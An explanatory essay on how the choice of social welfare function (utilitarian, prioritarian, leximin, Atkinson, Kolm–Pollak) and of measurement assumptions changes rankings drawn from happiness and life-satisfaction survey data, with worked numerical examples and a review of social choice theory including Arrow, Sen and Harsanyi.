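# How the choice of social welfare function changes the conclusions drawn from subjective well-being data

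## From survey answers to a ranking of groups

Subjective well-being is how happy or satisfied people say they are, usually on a scale of three to eleven answer categories. Economists, psychologists and statistical offices collect these answers and use them to judge which groups, countries or periods are better off. This requires a social welfare function, a rule that ranks populations or outcomes based on the well-being of every person in them. The most familiar rule compares average well-being. Other rules give extra weight to people who are badly off, and can rank the same two groups in the opposite order.

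Anyone who compares averages also makes assumptions about measurement, particularly about how much well-being separates one answer from the next. Changing those assumptions can alter a ranking just as changing the social welfare function can, so it is hard to discuss one without the other.

### The questions and who uses the answers

The General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972, asks, "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days?" Respondents choose between "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". The other standard question asks about life satisfaction. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which gives guidance to national statistical offices, words it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The Gallup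 World Poll, which covers about 140 countries, instead asks respondents to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to name the step on which they stand.

Marriage researchers, personality psychologists, mental-health epidemiologists and others outside economics wrote these questions for their own purposes between the 1920s and the 1970s, according to *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews the assumptions behind economists' use of the data.

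Governments are now among the main users. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries collected life-satisfaction answers in nationally representative household surveys, as the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports, and over half had put some measure of subjective well-being into a national well-being initiative. Some of these initiatives feed into budgets, and some governments add the answers to cost-benefit analyses. In Britain, life satisfaction is the implicit objective of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policy proposals, in the view of Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*

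The best-known ranking comes from the annual World Happiness Report. For the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by their average ladder answer over 2023–2025. Finland is first with 7.764, Saudi Arabia is 22nd with 6.817, and the United States is 23rd with 6.816.

### From an answer to a ranking

A researcher who says that one group is happier than another has inferred each person's well-being from a survey answer, treated different people's well-being as comparable, combined the well-being of each group's members into one figure and ranked the figures. Reporting a mean involves an assumption at each of these steps.

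Benjamin and colleagues observe that nearly all applications have to assume that question order, refusals and personal answering style have no systematic effects. Refusals are common. The GSS had a response rate of 51% in 2022, and the well-being survey of the UK's Office for National Statistics had a rate of 17% in early 2023. Question order is also a concern. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) reanalysed decades of GSS data in which the happiness question came after one about the respondent's marriage in every year except 1972.

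Researchers want to know about latent well-being, the unobserved well-being that a survey answer should indicate. The reporting function is the rule by which a person turns latent well-being into an answer. In symbols, R = r(H), where H is latent well-being, R is the answer, and r never falls as H rises. With the three GSS answers, two cut-offs define r. People whose well-being is below the lower cut-off answer "not too happy", people above the upper one answer "very happy", and everybody in between answers "pretty happy". Two people in the same band give the same answer even if one is much happier than the other.

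The bands put people in order, but their widths are unknown. A scale is ordinal if its numbers show only which levels of well-being are higher. It is cardinal if the sizes of the differences also carry information, as they do with weight or height. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) splits cardinality into two conditions. Linearity means that going from 6 to 7 is the same change as going from 2 to 3. Comparability means that one person's 7 represents the same level as another's. A respondent could break linearity by using the scale like the Richter scale for earthquakes, so that each further point stood for a tenfold increase in feeling.

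To take a mean, a researcher must decide what number to give each answer. The World Database of Happiness, in its *Study General Social Survey (2011)*, gives the American answers for 2008 as 13.9% "not too happy", 54.2% "pretty happy" and 31.5% "very happy". Coded 1, 2 and 3, these answers have a mean of 2.18. Stretching that coding evenly onto a range from 0 to 10 would give a mean of 5.9. The database reports 7.16 on its 0 to 10 range, so it must use different numbers for the same three answers.

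A measure that leaves out the middle answer still implicitly gives it a score. In a study of the fall in American happiness since 2020, described in ProMarket (2026), the economist Sam Peltzman subtracts the percentage "not too happy" from the percentage "very happy", which gives 17.6 points for 2008. Apart from rounding in the shares, this is 100 times the mean score when the answers are scored −1, 0 and +1, with "pretty happy" exactly halfway between the other two. It therefore ranks years just as the 1, 2, 3 coding does.

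Economists use the term cardinalization for an assignment of numbers to levels of well-being that fixes the relative size of differences as well as the order. In an earlier draft under the same title, Bond and Lang (2016) define it formally as any function q(H) that increases with happiness, H. There are infinitely many such functions. One of their examples assigns to each state of happiness the earnings a typical family would need to be in it. Bond and Lang treat happiness as ordinal, so that no cardinalization is the true one, but they add that their argument also holds if a true scale exists and nobody knows it. With a scale from 0 to 10, researchers normally use the answers themselves as the cardinalization. The OECD offers some support for this, saying that numbered scales prompt respondents to think of the intervals as equal more than scales with verbal labels do.

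Comparing well-being between people requires a separate assumption, usually that everyone shares one reporting function. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that this amounts to assuming such comparisons are possible, since a higher answer from one person than from another then implies higher well-being. If reporting functions differ, the inference fails. In an example from Bond and Lang, three-category data cannot distinguish men being happier than women from men having lower standards for calling themselves happy. If some people answer a little high and others a little low at random, the errors cancel in the average of a large sample, and Plant calls this noise. Bias is more dangerous. If Finns as a group used the scale differently from everyone else, interviewing more Finns would not correct the error.

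The next step is to combine individuals' well-being using a social welfare function. Taking the mean uses the utilitarian function, which adds up or averages well-being so that equal gains count equally, whoever receives them. A prioritarian function first applies a strictly concave transformation (a curve that rises ever less steeply) to each person's well-being and then adds up the results, so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Layard and Oparina note that policy evaluations using life satisfaction are typically utilitarian in this sense.

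Analysts usually choose the mean for statistical reasons that have little to do with ethics. The OECD recommends it because the median and the mode respond less to changes when there are only eleven categories. It also advises statistical offices to publish the share of people at 4 or below and the ratio between the top and bottom fifths. These figures are useful, but if the mean rises while the gap widens, readers still need a social welfare function to judge whether things have improved.

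Reporting a share instead of a mean also involves a choice. Fortune (2026) compares American age groups by the percentage "not too happy": 26% of those aged 18 to 35 in 2021–2024, against 20% of the middle-aged and 21% of people aged 56 and over. These figures require no assumption about the spacing between answers. But as a measure of how well a group is doing, the share counts only how many people fall below one cut-off, so it doesn't change when someone moves from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Comparing the groups also still assumes that young and old people draw the line between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" in the same place.

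Helliwell and colleagues give a range for each country's rank, 12th to 31st for Saudi Arabia and 12th to 30th for the United States, so the 0.001 difference between their scores means little. These ranges account for sample size, but not for the possibility that the steps of the ladder are unequal or that Saudis and Americans use it differently. For ordinal data, *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) sets a much stricter condition: a ranking by any statistic makes sense only if it stays the same under every increasing transformation of the scale.

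### An example with two groups

Take two groups of two people each. In group A both people have a well-being of 5. In group B one person has 2 and the other has 9.

| Group | Well-being | Average | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.236 |
| B | 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 2.207 |

B has the higher average, but A has the higher average square root, because the square root rises quickly at low levels and slowly at high ones. Going from 2 to 3 adds 0.32 to it, while going from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. B's unhappy person therefore lowers the group's average square root by more than its happy person raises it.

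Two researchers could use the square root for different reasons. One is confident that the numbers measure well-being in equal steps, but thinks a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The other wants a plain average of well-being, but suspects that steps on the scale shrink towards the top, so that a move from 8 to 9 improves a person's life less than a move from 2 to 3. Both do the same calculation and rank A first, so a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the choice reflects an ethical view or a belief about measurement.

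The ranking also depends on the amount of curvature. With well-being raised to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5 (the square root), B stays ahead, by 3.77 to 3.62. The order changes at a power of about 0.6. The square root is a plausible choice because it is close to the social welfare function that Layard and Oparina derived from the median answers of 2,068 British adults, assuming that life satisfaction is cardinal and comparable between people.

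### Bond and Lang's claim

Bond and Lang argue that published research on happiness has the same problem as the comparison of groups A and B. They re-examined nine prominent results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, how it changes over a lifetime, and the ranking of countries. None of the nine follows from the survey answers without further assumptions. They conclude that the findings depend heavily "on one's beliefs about the underlying distribution of happiness in society" or on the social welfare function one adopts.

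Survey answers in three or four categories show only how many people fall into each band. To estimate a group's average well-being, a researcher has to assume how well-being is distributed within the bands and beyond the outer cut-offs. The usual statistical model assumes a bell curve for each group, and choosing that shape means choosing a cardinalization. Bond and Lang (2019), in the *Journal of Political Economy*, show that unless the two groups' bell curves have exactly the same spread, another cardinalization reverses the order of the averages.

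One of the nine cases connects this to social welfare functions. Using life-satisfaction answers from 14 European countries, Bond and Lang estimated that, under the bell curve, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment lowers average well-being as much as a rise of 1.73 points in inflation. When they stretched the bottom of the scale, enlarging the differences among unhappy people, the figure rose to a little over 2. A modest stretch at the top brought it down to 1. Their explanation is that the people hit hardest by unemployment are plausibly near the bottom of the distribution. They write that stretching that end is equivalent to using a social welfare function that puts more weight on the least happy.

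How worrying this is depends partly on which scales one finds believable. Bond and Lang ask what the answers alone can establish, and for that purpose every cardinalization is equally good. Plant replies that cardinality is a matter of degree. After reviewing evidence on how people use scales, Plant concludes that the likely departures from cardinality are too small to overturn more than a few findings. In Plant's view, the worst case is that women turn out happier than men rather than the reverse, and the ranking of countries shifts slightly.

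That reply addresses only the measurement half of the claim. Even if every point on the scale were worth the same amount of well-being, and B therefore had the higher average, one could still prefer A. Bond and Lang acknowledge this in their 2016 draft, where they say that unless we are "very traditional utilitarians", being able to rank the means would not settle which policy to prefer. They don't pursue the point because it leads into moral philosophy, "an area in which we have no expertise".

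## What each social welfare function needs to know about well-being

Some social welfare functions require more informative well-being data than others. An average makes sense only if a one-point gain is worth the same to everyone, while a rule that compares the worst-off person in each outcome requires only knowing who is better off than whom. Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one ranking, has a standard method for working out these requirements. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1970 by extending the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 framework.

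### The invariance test

Sen proposed that a ranking should stay the same when someone replaces the well-being numbers with others that carry the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares this to switching from centimetres to inches. Let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) list the well-being of n people in one outcome, and let v list the same people's well-being in another. An invariance condition specifies a set of transformations that leave the information intact. A social welfare function meets the condition if, for every transformation in the set, it ranks the transformed u and v in the same order as the originals. When the set is larger, the numbers carry less information and fewer functions meet the condition.

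Ranking outcomes by lists of people's well-being assumes that nothing else matters to the ranking. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) traces this assumption to three conditions. The rule has to cover every possible pattern of well-being. If each person is as well off in one outcome as in another, the two outcomes have to count as equally good. And the ranking of two outcomes can't depend on how well off people would be in some third outcome. This last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

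The table gives the standard cases. In each formula, a can be any number, b can be any positive number, and a subscript i means the value may differ from person to person. The last column lists impartial rules, which ignore who has which level of well-being.

| What the numbers convey | Transformations that change nothing | Impartial rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own levels | φᵢ(uᵢ), each φᵢ increasing | None |
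| Each person's own levels and gains | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | None |
| Levels, compared between people | φ(uᵢ), one increasing φ for all | Leximin, maximin, the median |
| Gains, compared between people | aᵢ + buᵢ | Utilitarian |
| Levels and gains, both compared | a + buᵢ | Utilitarian, leximin, weights by rank |
| The same, with a fixed zero | buᵢ | Also the Atkinson family |
| The same, with a fixed unit | a + uᵢ | Also the Kolm–Pollak family |

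### Without comparisons between people

Arrow allowed only the information in the first row, so the numbers give each person's ranking of outcomes but can't be used to compare one person's well-being with another's. He proved that no rule can then satisfy independence, cover all possible preferences, respect unanimous preferences and avoid having a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

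An example with two people and three outcomes shows the difficulty. The outcomes, written with the first person's well-being followed by the second's, are X = (2, 6), Y = (6, 2) and Z = (7, 3). An impartial rule treats X and Y as equally good, because they differ only in who has which level. The first person's well-being can be relabelled so that 2 stays at 2 and 6 becomes 7, and the second person's so that 6 stays at 6 and 2 becomes 3. Each person's ranking of the outcomes is unchanged, so by Arrow's standard the information is the same. The relabelling turns Y into Z and leaves X as it was. The rule must therefore treat X and Z as equally good, and so also Y and Z, although both people are better off in Z.

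Sen showed that measuring the size of each person's own gains does not remove the contradiction. In the example, the first person's relabelling is the straight line 1.25u − 0.5 and the second person's is 0.75u + 1.5. Straight lines preserve the relative size of a person's own gains, so the contradiction remains. Blackorby and Bossert's general proof uses the same fact, since comparing two outcomes involves two numbers per person and a straight line passes through any two points. *Social Choice with Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1984) illustrates the result with diagrams. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that the relative size of someone's gains can only be seen with a third outcome, which independence rules out.

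Suppose every survey respondent uses the 0 to 10 scale in perfectly equal steps, but neither the size of the steps nor the starting point can be compared between people. The result implies that no impartial rule of this kind can then rank all outcomes, however good each person's answers are.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

If people's levels of well-being are comparable but their gains are not, the admissible transformations stretch or squeeze everyone's well-being in the same way. Under a few standard conditions, the rules whose rankings survive these transformations depend on a single position in the distribution. Maximin uses the well-being of the worst-off person, and the median rule uses that of the person in the middle. Leximin also survives. It compares the worst-off first and moves up to the next worst-off if they tie.

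*Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows that, under independence, if choices are equitable in a given sense whenever they affect only two people, they must be equitable in that same sense however many people they affect. Always favouring the worse-off person in two-person conflicts leads to leximin, which rules out any loss to the worst-off person, even for very large gains to everyone else.

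The utilitarian function fails the test with levels alone. In the earlier example of (5, 5) and (2, 9), taking the square root of everyone's well-being keeps all the levels in order but gives the first pair the higher average instead of the second.

The utilitarian function requires comparable gains, often called comparable units. Each person may have a different starting point, but one unit has to mean the same for everyone. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) presents a short proof, due to the mathematician John Milnor, that with this information the utilitarian function is the only impartial rule that counts a gain for everybody as an improvement.

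The proof begins with two outcomes that have the same total, such as (2, 9) and (5, 6). Subtracting 2 from the first person's well-being in both outcomes, and 6 from the second person's, leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). This doesn't change how much either person gains or loses between the outcomes, so the ranking can't change either. An impartial rule treats (0, 3) and (3, 0) as equally good, so the original outcomes must be equally good too. With more people, one alternates between sorting each outcome's numbers and subtracting until only zeros are left.

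The outcomes (5, 5) and (2, 9) have totals of 10 and 11. Taking half a point from each person in the second outcome gives (1.5, 8.5), which also totals 10 and is therefore as good as (5, 5). Both people are better off with (2, 9) than with (1.5, 8.5), so (2, 9) ranks above (5, 5).

A utilitarian needs comparable units to know the relative sizes of people's gains and losses, because their order alone doesn't determine whether the total rises. Roberts considers a policy that benefits one person and harms two others, each by less than the first gains. If the gain is 5 and the losses are 4 and 3, the total falls by 2. If the gain is 10 and the losses are the same, the total rises by 3, although the order of the gains and losses hasn't changed. Their relative sizes may have to come from comparisons with other outcomes.

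### What prioritarian functions require

Roberts shows that comparable levels and comparable units together don't provide enough information for a prioritarian. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, so that a gain of 4 to one person makes up for a loss of 2 to the other. Stretching or shrinking everybody's well-being around 10 doesn't change this information, so the rule must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10). It therefore can't give more weight to inequality as the gap widens.

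This leaves some room for distributive concern, because a rule can still give ranks fixed weights, with the largest on the worst-off person. But the trade-off between two people then depends on other people's well-being. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more people, only the utilitarian function remains if a rule must also disregard people whom a choice doesn't affect and respond smoothly to small changes.

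Prioritarian functions from the Atkinson family, which include the square root, need a fixed zero. Averaging square roots ranks (5, 5) above (2, 9). Adding two points to everyone's well-being changes the outcomes to (7, 7) and (4, 11), whose average square roots are 2.646 and 2.658, so the order reverses. Multiplying all the original numbers by ten would not change the ranking. An Atkinson prioritarian using a life-satisfaction scale therefore needs to know whether an answer of 0 means zero well-being or some level above or below it. A fixed zero also gives meaning to statements such as "three times as well off". Roberts thinks it is easier to see how someone might find such statements incomprehensible than how someone might find comparisons between gains incomprehensible.

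The Kolm–Pollak family has the opposite requirement. Adding two points to everyone never changes its rankings, but the size of the unit matters. With inequality aversion k at 0.1, the Kolm–Pollak function prefers (5, 5) to (2, 9). If a researcher halves the answers to fit a 0 to 5 scale and keeps the same k, the function prefers (1, 4.5) to (2.5, 2.5). Doubling k would restore the original order. A value of k is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale it was chosen for.

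The Atkinson function with α = 1 is an exception to the rule that prioritarians need comparable levels. It adds up the logarithms of well-being, so it ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's well-being. If one person's numbers are all twice as high as they should be, the product doubles in every outcome and the ranking stays the same. For a given set of people, then, this function requires a meaningful zero for each person and no other comparison between them. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that it has the same form as John Nash's bargaining solution. Other prioritarian functions in the two families do depend on who is at which level.

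### One population or two

Suppose that each person's survey answer, R, is a linear function of their latent well-being, H, so that R = a + bH. Everyone has the same b, but a differs, so some people consistently give higher answers than others with the same well-being.

A hypothetical policy affects two people, lowering Ana's well-being by 2 points and raising Ben's by 3. Ben's survey answers match his latent well-being, while Ana's are always 4 points too high.

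| | Ana | Ben | Change in total | Change in total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent well-being | 3 to 1 | 5 to 8 | +1 | −0.14 |
| Survey answers | 7 to 5 | 5 to 8 | +1 | +0.18 |

A utilitarian reaches the correct verdict from the answers, because Ana's four extra points are there both before and after the policy and cancel out. A prioritarian who uses the square root reaches the wrong verdict, because the answers make Ana look better off than Ben. She is actually worse off, so her loss should outweigh his gain.

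The utilitarian does need b to be the same for both people. If Ana reported each point of lost well-being as two points on the scale, her answers would fall by 4 and the total would appear to drop. The cancelling also requires Ana to use the scale the same way before and after the policy, and her answers to stay away from the ends of the scale, since someone who already answers 10 can't report an improvement. Researchers don't need to interview the same people twice, however, because two random samples from one population will have the same average a, apart from sampling error.

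Arrow's and Sen's frameworks hold the population fixed, so each person has a level of well-being in every outcome. A comparison between Finland and the United States involves different people, so each person's shift, a, no longer cancels out. The difference between the two countries' average answers is b times the difference in average well-being, plus the difference between the two averages of a.

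Two hypothetical towns, North and South, have three residents each. Well-being is 5, 6 and 7 in North and 4, 5 and 6 in South, but South's residents all give answers two points too high. North therefore has the higher average well-being, 6 against 5, while South has the higher average answer, 7 against 6. To rank the towns correctly, even a utilitarian needs answers whose levels are comparable between people, or at least reporting errors that have the same average in both towns. In this respect, rankings of countries by happiness rest on a stronger assumption than an evaluation of a policy within one country.

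Some economists have doubted that comparisons of well-being between people are meaningful. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend them with what they call the Same History Principle, under which two people with the same preferences and the same attributes, such as income and health, are equally well off. This provides a basis for comparing both levels of well-being and gains. Suppose Stacey would benefit more from change A than from change B. If Thom's situation before and after some change would match Stacey's before and after B, then Stacey would gain more from A than Thom would from his change.

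This argument seems a plausible defence of the idea that comparisons have meaning, but it doesn't show that survey answers reveal them. If Stacey and Thom had identical histories and still gave different answers, the principle would imply that at least one answer was misleading.

### Ranking outcomes with less information

Several researchers have asked how to use survey answers without assuming so much comparability. *Social Choice and Individual Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Hammond, Proto and Liberini, 2012) sorts people into types and considers the share of each type that would report being satisfied in given circumstances. A higher share indicates higher well-being for that type, but the size of the difference has no meaning.

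If the types are not comparable with each other, one outcome is clearly better only when no type's share falls and at least one rises. If their levels are comparable, somewhat more outcomes can be ranked. Suppose two types of equal size have satisfied shares of 60% and 80%, and a policy would change these to 85% and 65%. The second type loses, so the stricter condition doesn't rank the two outcomes. But the lower share has risen from 60% to 65% and the higher one from 80% to 85%, so the policy is an improvement under every rule that adds up the same increasing function of each share. A change to 55% and 95% would still be unranked, even though it raises the average.

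Hammond and colleagues also conclude that facts about reported well-being can't by themselves determine how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. They discuss a 2008 study in which Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used happiness data to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra income declines as people get richer. Using that estimate to set taxes requires the further ethical judgement that society should maximise the sum of reported happiness.

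Partial comparisons of well-being between people are sometimes enough for a utilitarian to judge a policy. In Sen's example, which Roberts discusses, Nero's enjoyment of the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans, even if nobody can say by how much. Similarly, Ben's reported gain of 3 outweighs Ana's reported loss of 2 as long as a point on Ben's scale is worth more than two-thirds of a point on Ana's. A utilitarian who is confident that it is worth at least 80% as much can approve the policy, but one who thinks it might be worth only half as much has to leave the question open.

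*Aggregating Subjective Well-Being for Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) makes a more ambitious proposal, an "as-if voting" mechanism. A government agency uses survey answers to estimate how small changes in several policies would affect each group's well-being, then treats the estimates as votes. Every person's vote has the same total size, and the estimates determine only how it is divided among the policies. Doubling all of a group's estimated effects makes no difference, so the mechanism doesn't require comparable scales.

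In their example, two-fifths of the population is old and three-fifths is young. Raising the tax on spirits by $1 per gallon raises the well-being index of the old by 3 and lowers the index of the young by 3. Spending another $100 million on national parks lowers the index of the old by 2 and raises the index of the young by 3. The agency treats a $1.25 tax change and a $125 million spending change as equally large. Scaled to a length of one, the vote of the old is 0.83 for the tax and −0.55 for parks, and the vote of the young is −0.71 for the tax and 0.71 for parks. The population-weighted averages are −0.09 for the tax and 0.20 for parks, so the agency cuts the tax by 11 cents and increases spending on parks by $25.3 million.

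If a direction of change would benefit every group, the mechanism moves the result that way. People also have almost nothing to gain by exaggerating their answers, whereas they could gain influence by exaggerating if they expected the government to add up scores. The mechanism avoids Arrow's result by giving up independence, so the decision on one policy can depend on which others the agency includes. Benjamin and colleagues don't find this objectionable, because including more policies reveals more about what matters to each group.

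Giving everyone an equal vote is still an ethical choice. With only one policy on the agenda, the mechanism counts how many people gain and how many lose, so small gains for 51% of the population outweigh severe losses for 49%. The agency also has considerable power because it decides how large a tax change counts as equivalent to a given change in spending. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this may be the biggest limitation in practice. Repeated use might also make policy cycle. And because the mechanism produces only small adjustments to existing policies, it can't be used to determine whether one country is happier than another.

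## Adding up well-being and giving priority to the worse off

Suppose that town X has three residents, with well-being of 4, 6 and 8, and town Y has three others, with 5, 5 and 7. Suppose also that these numbers are accurate, that the scale has equal intervals and a meaningful zero, and that each number represents the same level of well-being for all six people. X has the higher average, 6 against 5.67, but it also has the worst-off person. Under these assumptions, the ranking of the towns depends only on the social welfare function, and the main candidates give different rankings.

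### How the main functions rank the towns

The utilitarian function, W = w₁ + … + wₙ, ranks X above Y, by 18 to 17. A prioritarian function has the form W = g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a strictly concave function such as the square root. Different choices of g can rank X and Y differently. Leximin ranks Y higher because Y's worst-off resident has 5 and X's has 4.

Sufficientarians care most about whether people have enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a version of this view that sets a threshold, treats anyone above it as if they were exactly at it, and compares the sums of a concave function of the resulting numbers. Well-being above the threshold counts only to break ties, by simple addition. With a threshold of 4, X ranks higher because all six residents have enough and X has the larger total, but Y ranks higher if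 the threshold is above 4 and no higher than 7.

Economists use the Pigou–Dalton principle to test whether a social welfare function is sensitive to the distribution of well-being. Under this principle, a transfer is an improvement if a worse-off person gains exactly as much well-being as a better-off person loses, the gap between them shrinks, and nobody else gains or loses. For example, moving a point from the middle resident of X to the worst-off one changes 4, 6, 8 to 5, 5, 8. Leximin and all prioritarian functions rank the new distribution higher, while the utilitarian function ranks the two equally because the total is still 18. A sufficientarian function ranks the new distribution higher only if the recipient starts below the threshold.

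Town Y is the same as this improved version of X, except that its best-off resident has 7 instead of 8. Choosing between X and Y therefore means deciding whether the benefit of the transfer outweighs the best-off resident's loss of one point.

Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, uses "leaky" transfers, in which some well-being is lost on the way, to show how the functions differ. For example, the resident of X at 8 might give up one point for the resident at 4. If g is the logarithm, the transfer is an improvement as long as at least 0.57 of the point arrives. If g(w) = −1/w, which bends more sharply, 0.31 is enough. Under leximin, any amount is enough, while under the utilitarian function the transfer is never an improvement if anything leaks. Adler therefore places prioritarian functions between the other two. They come close to the utilitarian function when g is nearly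 straight and to leximin when it is very curved.

Rank-weighted functions also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, starting from the worst-off person, X and Y tie at 32. Under such a function, the ranking of two options can depend on the well-being of people the choice doesn't affect, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Able and Baker have 50 and 100 under the first option and 54 and 90 under the second, while Rick has the same well-being under both. With the same weights, the second option scores higher if Rick has 70, by 392 to 390, but the first scores higher if he has 10, by 230 to 228. Prioritarian functions avoid this because each person's contribution to the sum depends only on that person's own well-being.

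### The Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak formulas

To apply a prioritarian function, a researcher has to choose a curve. Most choose from two families, one named after the economist Anthony Atkinson and the other after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Each has one inequality-aversion parameter, α or k, which sets how fast the weight on a gain falls as its recipient's well-being rises.

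| | Atkinson (α > 0) | Kolm–Pollak (k > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| g(w) | w^(1−α) / (1−α), or ln w if α = 1 | −e^(−kw) |
| Equally distributed equivalent | [(1/n) Σ wᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), or (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/n) if α = 1 | −(1/k) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(−kwᵢ)] |
| Weight on a small gain at 4, relative to one at 8 | 2^α | e^(4k) |

The equally distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It ranks groups of equal size in the same order as the sum of g, but is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as well-being. At α = 0, it is the ordinary average.

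| Inequality aversion | Town X (4, 6, 8) | Town Y (5, 5, 7) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (utilitarian) | 6.00 | 5.67 | X |
| α = 1 | 5.77 | 5.59 | X |
| α = 2 | 5.54 | 5.53 | X |
| α = 3 | 5.32 | 5.47 | Y |
| As α grows without limit | 4 | 5 | Y |

The ranking of X and Y reverses at an α of about 2.08. Going from X to Y, the lowest well-being rises from 4 to 5, while the other two fall from 6 to 5 and from 8 to 7. At α = 2, g(w) is −1/w, so the rise adds 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.050 to the total. The two falls subtract 0.033 and 0.018, or 0.051 together, so X stays just ahead. At α = 3, the rise adds about a third more than the two falls subtract, so Y ranks higher.

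The Kolm–Pollak ranking also reverses, with Y overtaking X at a k of about 0.38. At k = 0.2 the equivalents are 5.74 for X and 5.58 for Y, and at k = 0.5 they are 5.38 and 5.47. The extra weight on the worse-off of two people depends on the ratio between their levels in the Atkinson family and on the difference in the Kolm–Pollak family. Two people at 1 and 2 are therefore weighted like two at 4 and 8 under Atkinson, and like two at 8 and 9 under Kolm–Pollak.

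This matters most at the bottom of the scale. If α is 1 or more, one person with a well-being of zero reduces the whole group's equivalent to zero, however well everyone else is doing. This is a problem for life-satisfaction surveys, in which some people answer 0. A Kolm–Pollak function avoids this problem and can also handle negative well-being.

### Extra income and extra well-being

A person can care about the worse off without being a prioritarian. Utilitarians usually favour giving money to the poor too, because they expect an extra dollar to do more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income.

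Suppose every doubling of income adds two points of well-being, and someone earning $20,000 is at 4, which puts someone earning $80,000 at 8. Another $1,000 adds 0.14 points for the poorer person and 0.036 for the richer one, so a utilitarian thinks the money does nearly four times as much good if it goes to the poorer person. A prioritarian with α = 1 uses the same gains but counts a point gained at 4 twice as much as a point gained at 8, which raises the ratio to nearly eight.

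The two views differ more clearly when money isn't involved. If a treatment would add half a point to either person's well-being, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one patient to the other, but a prioritarian would treat the person at 4.

An inequality-aversion parameter for incomes can therefore reflect how quickly the effect of extra money on well-being shrinks as income rises, priority for people with less well-being, or both. Researchers who apply such a parameter to life-satisfaction answers risk counting the first effect twice, since the answers should already reflect how much money affects well-being.

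### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The classical utilitarians offered little justification for adding up well-being rather than combining it some other way, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply one in 1955. His aggregation theorem is about prospects, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it has three premises:

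1. How good prospects are for each person follows expected utility theory. That is, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is better for the person than another whenever its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
2. How good prospects are overall, from a moral point of view, follows the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle. Two prospects that are equally good for everyone are also equally good overall.

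Harsanyi showed that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with an example. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. A banana is best for both of them, with a utility of 1, and a coconut is worst, with a utility of 0. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6.

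Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. Write V for the moral utility of an outcome, and set it at 0 when both get coconuts. By the second premise,

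½ V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people the fruit they like is the sum of the values of giving it to each of them alone. The value of giving only Ann an apple is proportional to her utility, because replacing the apple with a 60% chance of a banana would make the prospect neither better nor worse for anybody. The same goes for Bob and his strawberry. The overall value is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

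This isn't yet utilitarianism, because the weights could differ between people. That is why Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as deriving "weighted utilitarian" rules. A fourth premise, impartiality, rules out such differences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that one can then use the same utility scale for everyone and add up the utilities.

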